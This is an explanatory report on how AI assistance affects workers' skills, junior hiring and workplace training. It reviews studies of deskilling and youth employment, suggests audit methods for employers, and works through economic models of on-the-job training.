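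On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, 17 percentage points below those who hadn't. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks, although all of them finished both and four of the 26 without AI did not. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what AI writes. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which probably taught them this skill.

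Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
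| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The slowest group learned the least, so time spent on a task doesn't reliably show how much someone learned. But these groups were very small, and the developers chose how to work, so ability may explain part of the difference. The quiz also came right after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible. Someone who kept using Trio for months might catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they did not test them.

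### Workers who kept their gains

The best evidence of lasting benefit comes from customer-support agents who kept some of their gains when their AI assistant broke down. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that agents who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the most. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who had used the assistant also outperformed those who had never had it, even during outages, which suggests that time on the job doesn't fully explain the gains.

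The kind of help may explain why these agents learned when the Polish doctors apparently didn't. The assistant suggested replies modelled on those of the company's best agents, which a person can remember and reuse. A box around a growth gives a doctor much less to remember. The agents also had more to learn, since the less skilled ones gained most from the assistant, while the most skilled got slightly faster but had a small decline in quality. Outages are also short, so they don't show what happens after years of use. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

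Some people also seem to learn from AI while doing ordinary work. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128,569 public chatbot conversations about coding and writing. In 31.9% of their messages, users showed some mental effort, such as applying an answer or following it up. In 4.9%, they did something deeper, such as testing or extending an idea. Deeper messages were more common in coding, where users have to think again when a program fails, and in conversations where the chatbot explained things or gave feedback. Like other usage logs, though, these conversations show opportunities to learn but don't measure what anyone learned.

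### What to test and how often

Because the evidence is mixed, an employer can't assume that its staff are losing skills or keeping them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with AI and without it as separate indicators, and the same audits would suit other workplaces. They should cover only the skills the organisation has decided to protect, and should begin before it introduces the tool.

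Choosing the days or cases without AI at random stops people from picking the easy ones. The Polish centres came close to this by switching the software on or off according to the date. Offices can also use outages as tests if they record when each one began and ended. When staff take a test at a computer, telling them not to use AI won't stop all of them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only lowered this to about 25%, and recording screens solved the problem.

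The number of cases needed in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, is roughly:

cases = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, takes about 820 procedures before and 820 after. A department that does 1,000 colonoscopies a quarter and switches the AI off for one in five would need about a year to collect 820 without it. Results for individuals are far less reliable. A doctor whose true rate is 28% could easily score from 20% to 37% over 100 procedures, so managers should judge teams and use individual scores only to offer help.

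A running total can give earlier warning. For each procedure without AI, the department adds the old detection rate (0.284) and subtracts 1 if the doctor found an adenoma. After 400 procedures, the total will usually be within 18 of zero if the detection rate hasn't changed, but about 24 if the rate has fallen by 6 percentage points. Okumura and colleagues tracked their doctors with a more elaborate version of this method, called *cumulative summation*. Checking the total every week will produce more false alarms, so the department should investigate a high total before concluding that skills have fallen.

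### When patients are involved

Switching off a tool that helps patients just to test the staff is hard to justify. In Poland, the researchers considered it acceptable because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care, and results from trials and studies of everyday practice still conflict on how much the software helps. After the Swedish result, the same argument would be much weaker for breast screening, because screening without AI would miss about seven more of every 100 women with cancer.

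Radiologists can take the test on old scans with known outcomes, including enough normal ones to reveal false alarms. If they already read some new scans before seeing the AI's answer, to stay in practice, the hospital can score those readings too, and patients still benefit from both the radiologist's reading and the AI's. Colonoscopy is harder to test because the doctor has to find the growth while the camera is inside the patient. A colleague could watch the AI's output on a separate screen and point out anything the doctor misses. According to the editorial on the Japanese study, researchers have already used this arrangement in a trial. But the score may be too low if doctors find less when they know the AI is backing them up. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

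If a hospital switches the AI off for real patients, an ethics committee should approve the plan, patients should know about it, and clinicians should keep using the tool for high-risk cases. The hospital also needs a rule for stopping early if results without the AI are clearly worse.

### Decide in advance when to act

The organisation should compare the whole confidence interval with the largest loss it decided beforehand to tolerate. Suppose a department will accept a fall of up to 3 points. If even the largest fall in the interval is smaller than that, the department can carry on. If even the smallest is larger, it should change how staff use the tool or give them more practice without it. The Polish interval (a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points) and the Norwegian one for experienced doctors (from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7) both include a 3-point fall. A department with either result should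 therefore keep testing, although people have cited the first as proof of harm and the second as reassurance. It could also add some unaided practice in the meantime, since this requires few resources.

When unaided scores fall too far, a few weeks without the tool can help show why. If scores recover quickly, staff had probably become less attentive, and regular days without AI may be enough. If scores stay low, staff probably need retraining. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". A hospital group that tries a remedy should therefore start with half of its departments, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest.

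The limit needs review every few years. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. A hospital that had kept testing every surgeon on open operations might have recorded a steep decline in a skill that many no longer needed.

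## Track entry-level jobs and apprenticeships

An employer that tests all its staff can still miss that it has stopped training their replacements, so an evaluator also needs to count beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), updated in August 2026, provides the most closely watched count for the United States. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026.

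### How the researchers get to 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using a rating of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. Chandar's *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026) lists computer programmers and proofreaders among the most exposed and bus mechanics among the least. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The shortfall is:

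1 − (1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

For every 100 young people who had jobs exposed to AI in 2022, 89 had them in 2026. If employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in other occupations, the number would have been 110, so the actual number is 19% lower. Only about half of that gap is jobs that disappeared, and the rest is growth that occurred only in other occupations.

The figure also doesn't mean that 19% of young people are out of work. In 2022, 57% of this age group worked in exposed jobs, so the losses there lowered the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other jobs added back about 4. Someone who would have become a programmer may now be learning to be a home health aide. That person is still gaining skills, but the software industry has one fewer beginner.

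The same calculation gave 15% on July 2025 data. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16% as their main results, but those figures came from a model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they don't belong on the same trend line as the 19%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers came mainly from hiring, since they became less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Firms seem to be keeping their junior workers and hiring fewer new ones.

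The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main results every month, and in October 2026 it still described the declines as deepening. Single months are noisy, though. ADP Research reported that young people's employment in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June than a year earlier, and Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, put the fall in July at 3%. An employer or ministry should look at a year of figures before concluding that the hiring trend has reversed.

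### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as correlations, but two of them suggest that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment. Their employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but not in those where people mostly work alongside it. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use AI most.

In *‘It’s not going away’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that critics instead blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology firms, and remote work. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate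 increases affected office jobs.

The overhiring explanation is easier to check, because if technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, the gap should mostly disappear when those firms are left out. It shrinks only slightly, and it hardly changes when computer occupations are left out. This also counts against blaming the gap on a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for American firms.

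Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and the link remained. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than payroll records.

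The next table compares only the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so its first figure differs slightly from the 19%.

| What the comparison adjusts for | How far young people's employment growth fell behind |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15 points |
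| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | 8 points |

By the usual 5% standard, the last two gaps could be due to chance. But it isn't clear that adjusting for degrees is right. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates than the others do. If AI does the work that graduates learned to do at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged these graduates' education and employers noticed, the adjustment corrects a real distortion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

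The starting date matters here, as it did in the study of university grades. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those 30 points only reversed the earlier rise. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) acknowledges that the decline becomes clear only in 2024 once the estimates allow for each firm's overall hiring. The researchers think other causes contributed to the earlier part of the decline. In the August revision, the estimates that allow for firms' hiring still mostly pointed to a decline, but they shifted when the researchers improved their data processing.

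### What government data show

Firms that use ADP are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, where it could have been zero. The two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did well in the survey. The payroll result is therefore more believable for junior analysts and programmers than for young workers in general.

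Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extended the comparison to September 2026 with a monthly government survey of households. In their November version, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs was almost the same in the latest 15 months as in 2022. It grew by 8% in other jobs. Among people aged 30 to 49, employment grew by 9% in exposed jobs and 4% in others. Comparing the young with their elders gives:

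1 − (1.00 / 1.08) / (1.09 / 1.04) ≈ 0.12

So young people fell about 12% behind, even though they lost no exposed jobs overall. Almost all of this gap appeared after June 2025. Its size also depends heavily on the weighting. It shrinks to about 2% when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, regardless of how many people it contains.

Meng and Chen's finding that most weakens the AI explanation is that similar gaps opened after earlier recessions. Using employers' records, they sorted industries by today's AI exposure and looked at what had happened in those industries around past recessions. Young workers in the more exposed industries fell behind by 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after that of 2008–09, compared with 16% recently. There were no chatbots in 2001, so a weak economy can produce a similar gap without AI. But exposed industries also shed older workers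 in those recessions, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. The recent gap is also much larger than Meng and Chen usually found outside recessions. They conclude that they can't tell from the data whether AI is a cause.

They also show that the share of the recent relative decline due to weaker hiring depends on who counts as hired. If they count everyone, the share is about a fifth, although that estimate is very uncertain. If they exclude people who joined and left within the same three months, it is more than three-fifths. The narrower count is better for evaluating training, since few people learn a profession in under three months.

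### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Comparing firms should get closer to the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official employment records. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest differences.

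By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in American firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors.

The studies probably disagree partly because they identified adopters differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what their employers had done, while Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger looked for firms that had advertised for workers with generative AI skills. A firm that recruits AI specialists may be rebuilding its work around the technology, which goes much further than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Job advertisements also miss firms whose staff use AI without any specialist.

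The Danish records end in December 2024, and almost all of the gap in Meng and Chen's household survey appeared after that. A comparison between firms would also miss a change that affected all of them, such as every employer hiring fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that this would bias their result towards zero. Still, young people's employment in Denmark had begun to fall before the records ended, and whatever the cause, the decline did not come from the firms that had taken up chatbots.

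Iscenko and Curto Millet raise a different doubt, also described in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. In highly exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. Young people may simply suffer more from any hiring slowdown because more of them are looking for a first job. But advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to advertise more posts they don't seriously intend to fill.

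Meng and Chen cite research that links firms' use of Copilot, an AI assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. This doesn't prove that Copilot created the jobs, because growing firms may also be more likely to buy such tools.

Overall, the evidence suggests that young Americans have found it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI than into others, but it doesn't show how much AI has contributed. Losing a year of trainees hurts a profession whatever the cause, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. After an ordinary slump, firms may start hiring again on their own. If AI has taken over the tasks that beginners used to do, they may not, and someone would have to pay for beginners' practice or find another way to provide it.

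### Fewer students are choosing computing

Students may be reacting to these reports. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges in autumn 2026. Graduate enrolment in the field fell by 10.4%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The 2026 figures are preliminary, but the Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* also describes declines in computer science at every level in autumn 2025.

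The figures show that students are moving away from computing in particular, so there will probably be fewer computing graduates by about 2030. They don't show the cause, though a Clearinghouse researcher quoted by Michigan Public (2026) linked the 2025 decline both to AI and to a fall in the number of international students. The figures also don't show that the remaining students are learning less, or that there will be a shortage, because employers may need fewer programmers by then. In Peterson's model, a well-informed planner moves time away from a skill whose wage is about to fall.

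Enrolment also covers every year of a degree, so it can hide a sharp change in intake. If the four year groups had been equal in size and only the first-year group had shrunk, a 12.4% fall in the total would mean that the intake had roughly halved. If older students also switched subject, the intake could have fallen by much less. An evaluator should therefore ask colleges how many new students they enrol and employers how many people apply for each junior post. Without the number of applicants, an evaluator could attribute a future fall in junior employment to employers' reluctance to hire when the cause was a lack of applicants.

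### A headcount of juniors does not measure training

Meng and Chen point out that their data show neither training nor later careers, and the same is true of the payroll records. The number of juniors can even move in the opposite direction from the amount of training. If hiring is steady and nobody leaves early:

juniors employed = beginners hired per year × years until they can work independently

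A firm that hires 20 beginners a year and takes three years to train them employs 60 juniors. If better teaching, perhaps with an AI tutor, cuts training to two years, the firm will employ only 40 juniors but still produce 20 independent workers a year, so the lower headcount would wrongly suggest harm. If instead the firm hires 15 beginners a year and they need four years, because AI does the work they would have learned from, it will still employ 60 juniors but produce only 15 independent workers a year, a loss the headcount would not show.

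Age is also a poor measure of experience. A 35-year-old who moves into IT support is a beginner, but a count of 22-to-25-year-olds leaves this person out. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT appeared, especially IT support and office work. Earnings grew faster for those who switched than for other employed Danes. If chatbots are opening these jobs to newcomers, that is a gain in access. The researchers found no such effect in teaching or accountancy, which require years of formal education. They didn't test whether the newcomers could do their new jobs without a chatbot.

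### What employers should record

Employers can see much more than national statistics can. These five indicators follow beginners through the training pipeline, and each needs a check.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Time to independent practice | Months until half of a year's intake passes a fixed test without AI | Managers sign people off early because AI hides what they can't do |
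| Supervised hours | Hours a month in which an experienced colleague watches or discusses the beginner's work | The colleague only approves AI output |
| Variety of cases | The formula below | The beginner passes the cases straight to AI |
| Promotion | Share of each year's intake promoted within a fixed number of years | The firm lowers its standards to fill senior posts |
| Completed apprenticeships | Number who pass the final examination each year | The examination gets easier |

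When employers measure time to independence, they should count people who leave as not having passed. Otherwise a firm could appear to train people faster just because its slower learners gave up.

One way to measure variety is to work out the share of a beginner's time that goes to each kind of case (*p*₁, *p*₂ and so on):

variety = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...)

A junior lawyer who divides her time equally between four kinds of contract has a variety score of 4. Suppose AI takes over most of the drafting for three of them, so she spends 85% of her time on the fourth kind and 5% on each of the others. Her score falls to about 1.4, even though she works the same hours and her firm employs the same number of juniors. A low score isn't always bad, since a specialist may need to see many similar cases. The employer should compare her score with those of earlier trainees who became competent.

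Supervised hours and variety of work can change within weeks of an AI tool's arrival, while promotion takes years, so employers should record all three for each year's entrants. They should also reconstruct these figures for a few pre-AI intakes if old timesheets and case files allow it.

The same records can show whether a redesigned junior job teaches anything. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. Some of these tasks involved reviewing AI output, which gives juniors practice in checking work but not in doing it. An employer with several offices could introduce the redesigned job in a randomly chosen half and compare how long beginners in each group take to pass the test of independent work.

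### Use apprenticeship records where they exist

Formal apprenticeships are much easier to track, because each has a starting date, a training plan and usually a final examination. In Germany, apprentices divide their time between an employer and a vocational school. Regional chambers register their contracts and hold the examinations, so the employer doesn't decide alone who has qualified. None of the employment studies above reports on apprentices separately, so they don't show whether formal systems protect training better than ordinary junior jobs do.

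A ministry could find out by applying the "kept pace" calculation to apprenticeships. Suppose new contracts fall by 12% in IT and office occupations, which are exposed to AI, and by 4% in the building trades. New contracts in the exposed occupations are then about 8% lower than if they had kept pace with the building trades (1 − 0.88 / 0.96). As with the payroll figures, the ministry should check how the two groups moved in earlier recessions before attributing the gap to AI. Changes in subsidies or in the number of school leavers could also affect one group more than the other.

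Counting the applicants who can't find a place and the places that stay empty also helps to separate employers' decisions from young people's. If many applicants can't find a place, employers are probably offering too few. Many empty places may mean that young people are avoiding the occupation, as American students now seem to be avoiding computing. Germany's employment agency already counts both.

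The ministry should watch new contracts more closely than the total number of apprentices. In a three-year apprenticeship, a 30% fall in new contracts lowers the total by only about 10% in the first year, because the two earlier intakes are still training. The number of newly qualified workers won't fall until the smaller intake finishes at the end of the third year.

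## Estimate the long-run cost of training fewer beginners

A firm that takes on fewer beginners saves money immediately, but any shortage of trained people comes years later. Nobody can measure that shortage yet, so economists have built models to predict it. The predictions depend on assumptions about how people learn at work and who pays for their training.

### The bargain behind workplace training

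A new lawyer spends long hours reviewing contracts for less pay than the work is worth, partly to learn from the firm's partners. Much of what the partners know is tacit, so she can't learn it from a book. The firm recovers the cost of the partners' time from the difference between what she brings in and what she earns. Apprentices can also compensate employers for training by working harder. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) finds that under the most profitable contract for the employer, the apprentice works inefficiently hard for little or no pay.

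Without some payment of this kind, a firm has little reason to train anyone in skills that other firms also want. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a rival can hire the person after the training, and can afford to pay more because it has no training costs to recover. In *The AI Becker problem*, a post on Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano explains how routine work eased this problem. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, so it recovered the cost of training her before she was valuable enough for rivals to hire away.

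Suppose a firm spends $200,000 of its partners' time on a beginner whose work brings in $250,000 more than her pay. The firm is $50,000 ahead even if she leaves the day her training ends. If AI takes over $150,000 of that work, the firm is $100,000 behind. It can recover the money only by keeping her after her training and paying her less than she could earn elsewhere, but a rival that trained nobody can offer her more. Each firm does best by leaving the training to others, and if all firms do this, they will run short of trained people.

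In practice, firms pay for some general training, because workers don't leave for every better offer and other employers can't easily tell who has learned well. Becker's problem is worst in trades where workers change jobs often and other employers can easily judge their skill.

### Garicano and Rayo's ratio

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when the bargain survives if AI does the menial tasks. AI raises the floor, meaning how much a beginner must know to be of any use to the firm. It may also raise the ceiling, meaning what a fully trained person can produce. Garicano and Rayo combine the two in an *expertise leverage ratio*:

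R = output of a fully trained person / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If R is above Euler's number, e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI, and it lasts a fixed length of time. If R is below e, senior staff have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

Some accounts still use an earlier definition of the ratio, which divides the value of an expert with AI by the value of AI alone. They include Garicano's September 2025 talk *AI and the Future of Talent* and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). This definition can make training look safer than it is. Suppose an expert with AI produces $400,000 a year, AI alone produces $130,000, and a novice just good enough to improve on AI produces $160,000 with its help. The earlier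 ratio is 3.1, which is above the threshold. The newer ratio divides by the novice's output instead and is 2.5, which is below the threshold.

### Where e comes from

The figure of 1/e (about 37%) first appeared in a model without AI. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) found that a profit-maximising firm first trains a novice for free until the novice produces that share of a fully trained person's output. The novice then earns the rest of the knowledge by working. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that the master shares secrets "at a rate just fast enough to keep you from abandoning them".

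The threshold for AI can be reconstructed by adding a floor to a simple version of that model. Let Y be what a fully trained person produces in a year, T the length of training in years, and r the discount rate, which measures how much less people value money that comes a year later. The novice is unpaid during training and keeps everything they produce afterwards. At time t, they could leave and produce y(t) a year with what they already know. The firm releases just enough knowledge to make staying equally attractive:

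y(t) / r = e^(−r(T − t)) × Y / r

The novice's output therefore grows at rate r until it reaches Y. The firm keeps that output during training, and its value at the start is:

profit = T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the novice starts with less knowledge and the firm waits longer for the most valuable years. Profit is highest when T = 1/r, and the novice then starts at Y/e.

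Now suppose AI makes a novice useless to the firm until they can produce m a year. If Y/m is above e, the firm's preferred starting point, Y/e, is already above m, and the old plan still works. If Y/m is below e, the firm has to give away more knowledge at the start. Training then lasts ln(Y/m)/r years and earns the firm m × ln(Y/m)/r. With a discount rate of 10%, the results are:

| | Before AI | Ratio above e | Ratio below e |
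|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output when fully trained | $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly output of a novice just able to beat AI | None needed | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Ratio | None | 4 | 1.5 |
| Yearly output at the start of paid-for training | $110,000 | $147,000 | $200,000 |
| Length of training | 10 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| Firm's profit per trainee, valued at the start | $1.10 million | $1.47 million | $0.81 million |

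If recruiting a trainee and bringing them up to the starting level costs the firm $900,000, training is profitable before AI and in the second column of figures, but not in the third.

A ratio below e doesn't prove that training will collapse. If the fully trained person in the last column produced $400,000, the ratio would be 2 and training would last 6.9 years, but the firm would make $1.39 million, which is more than it made before AI. Shorter training isn't a loss in itself. Garicano and Rayo consider the old training period inefficiently long because the firm extends it to get more work out of the novice. Someone who qualifies in four years instead of ten is better off, as long as a firm is still willing to train them.

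As the ratio approaches 1, a fully trained person produces hardly more than someone who can barely beat AI. Losing such experts would reduce output only slightly, so training them would require another justification, such as the need for people who can cope when the AI fails.

### A model of growth across generations

A model by the economist Enrique Ide can show what happens when everybody trains fewer people, which Garicano and Rayo's model can't do because it covers only one firm and one trainee. In Ide's model, people spend the first half of their careers as beginners and the second half as experts. Each expert needs several beginners to do routine tasks, and every beginner who works beside an expert becomes as skilled as that expert. The best experts each leave several equally good successors, while the weakest attract no beginners, so average skill rises from one generation to the next.

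When AI takes over some routine tasks, each of the best experts needs fewer beginners. The other beginners still find jobs, but with weaker experts, so they learn less and later have less to pass on. Output jumps when firms adopt AI, then grows more slowly than it would have without AI, and eventually falls below the level it would have reached. This can happen even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall.

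Ide illustrates this with an example in which machines are twice as productive as beginners and the number of beginners per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output rises by 68% immediately, but three generations later it is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation.

An earlier version of the model led to a rough estimate of the cost in annual growth:

Δg = 100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

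- **Δg** is the fall in annual growth, in percentage points.
- **g** is annual growth without the extra automation, here 0.02, or 2%.
- **a** is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over.
- **x**, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the passing on of skill depends on entry-level work, here 0.65.
- **θ**, between 0 and 1, describes how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. At 0.5, the value used here, each doubling of skill leaves a quarter as many experts.
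- **T** is the number of years in a generation, from starting work to training others, here 20.

The term a·x^(1/θ) works like a fall in the number of beginners who learn from each top expert. If AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, that fall is 0.05 × 0.65² = 0.021, or about 2%. The remaining 0.979 raised to the power 0.5/20 is 0.99947, so annual growth falls by 102 × 0.00053, or about 0.05 percentage points. If AI takes over 30% of the tasks, the number of beginners per expert in effect falls by about 13%, and annual growth falls by about 0.35 percentage points.

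A loss of 0.35 percentage points in annual growth would leave output 6.6% lower after 20 years and 12.7% lower after 40. If the same automation had raised output by 10% at the start, the slower growth would take about 28 years to cancel the gain. Whether the initial gain is worth the slower growth depends on how much weight people give to the next generation. In Ide's model, automation reduces total welfare only if that weight is large enough.

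The result is also very sensitive to x, which is hard to measure. With 30% of tasks automated, an x of 0.4 would cut the loss to 0.13 points, and an x of 0.9 would raise it to 0.71. The range from 0.05 to 0.35 points reflects only different amounts of automation, so the real uncertainty is much wider.

### Why firms automate too much in this model

Training under one of the best experts may be worth far more to a beginner than to the expert. Suppose the expert would earn $30,000 more by using AI than by taking on a beginner, but the training would add $200,000 to the beginner's later earnings. Both would gain if the beginner paid the expert $50,000. But the beginner doesn't have $50,000, and banks won't lend against knowledge they can't check or repossess. The beginner can only offer to work for less, and even working for free wouldn't make up the $30,000. The expert therefore chooses AI,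 although the beginner loses more than the expert gains.

This explanation fits the competition for places at elite firms. Ide cites acceptance rates of 0.6% at McKinsey and 1% at BCG, though firms also reject applicants whose ability they doubt. The explanation fits pay less well, since new consultants and bankers earn far more than zero and could offer to work for less. Ide treats very long hours as a form of low pay, but if beginners could still accept less, the model's reason for excessive automation would disappear.

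AI that helps experts could reverse the slowdown. An expert who needs less time to supervise each project can run more projects, and may train more beginners in total even if each project needs fewer. AI that advises weaker experts could also narrow the gap between them and the best, so that beginners who learn from them lose less. But beginners might have less reason to learn the work if they could rely on the same AI later without having learned it.

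### When the same technology can help or harm

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which people learn from the tasks they do themselves. Cheaper AI takes over existing entry-level work, but it also helps managers create new work for beginners. Where people can learn a lot on the job, the model often has two possible long-run outcomes for the same price of AI. In one, skilled managers keep creating new tasks, and beginners learn enough from those tasks to become skilled managers. In the other, AI does most of the entry-level work, few people learn, and there are few skilled managers to create new tasks.

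Cheaper AI makes the good outcome better and the bad one worse. At the extreme, AI does all the entry-level work and learning on the job stops, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Workers bear almost all of the loss, and firms' profits are about the same in both outcomes, so an evaluator who looked only at company accounts could miss the loss. Firms don't avoid the trap on their own because each one has only a small effect on how much people learn across an industry and ignores that effect.

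Afrouzi and colleagues also describe a model by Friebel, Huang and others in which firms alternate between a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom, and a diamond, with more people in the middle. If that model is right, a few years of weak junior hiring could be part of a cycle. In Afrouzi and colleagues' own model, however, an industry in the bad outcome tends to stay there.

### Do the assumptions hold?

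The models differ on what routine work does for beginners. In Garicano and Rayo's, beginners do it in exchange for training, and the work itself need not teach them anything. In Ide's, it gets them a place beside an expert, while in Afrouzi and colleagues', beginners learn by doing the work. A junior who reviews contracts at home for a partner she never meets is exchanging work for training in Garicano and Rayo's sense, but gets no training in Ide's because she doesn't work beside an expert.

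There is some evidence for both kinds of learning. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of a large American company, where younger software engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with an unfamiliar programming library supports the idea that people learn by doing the work, since developers who had AI help learned less. But in an extension of Ide's model, automating routine tasks that involve no real contact with the expert raises output without weakening learning, so an employer should find out which tasks those are before protecting all routine work from automation.

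The assumption that AI cannot hold tacit knowledge looks weaker. The customer-support assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study passed on the habits of a company's best agents, including to people who had never worked beside them. If AI can do this for law or surgery, a beginner won't need to train under a top expert to learn what that expert knows. Ide accepts that AI could make expertise easier to learn. The main models leave out this effect, so they probably overstate the loss in work where AI teaches well. They may still be right about work that beginners learn mostly by watching someone deal with clients or patients.

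The amount of junior work can also change. Ide cites an estimate that 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. In Ide's model, growth speeds up instead of slowing down when new technology creates tasks that beginners do better than machines. The history of new job titles is encouraging, but it doesn't show that beginners will be able to do the new tasks.

Faster training would help too. With 2% annual growth and a 20-year generation, output grows by 49% per generation. Automating 30% of entry-level tasks would cut that to 39%. If better teaching shortened the generation to about 16 and a half years, annual growth would return to 2%. That would offset the largest loss in the estimate, but nobody has shown that AI can prepare people to train others three or four years sooner.

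### What would count against each model

The fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI fits all of these models, but it also fits explanations unrelated to learning. Growth figures won't show which explanation is right either, since annual growth often varies by more than a percentage point for other reasons. It is better to test the step in each model that causes the loss.

| Model | Evidence against it | Data needed |
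|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | Training gets less profitable where the ratio is above e, or keeps its old length where the ratio is below e | Pay, length of training, and output of fully trained people and of novices just able to beat AI |
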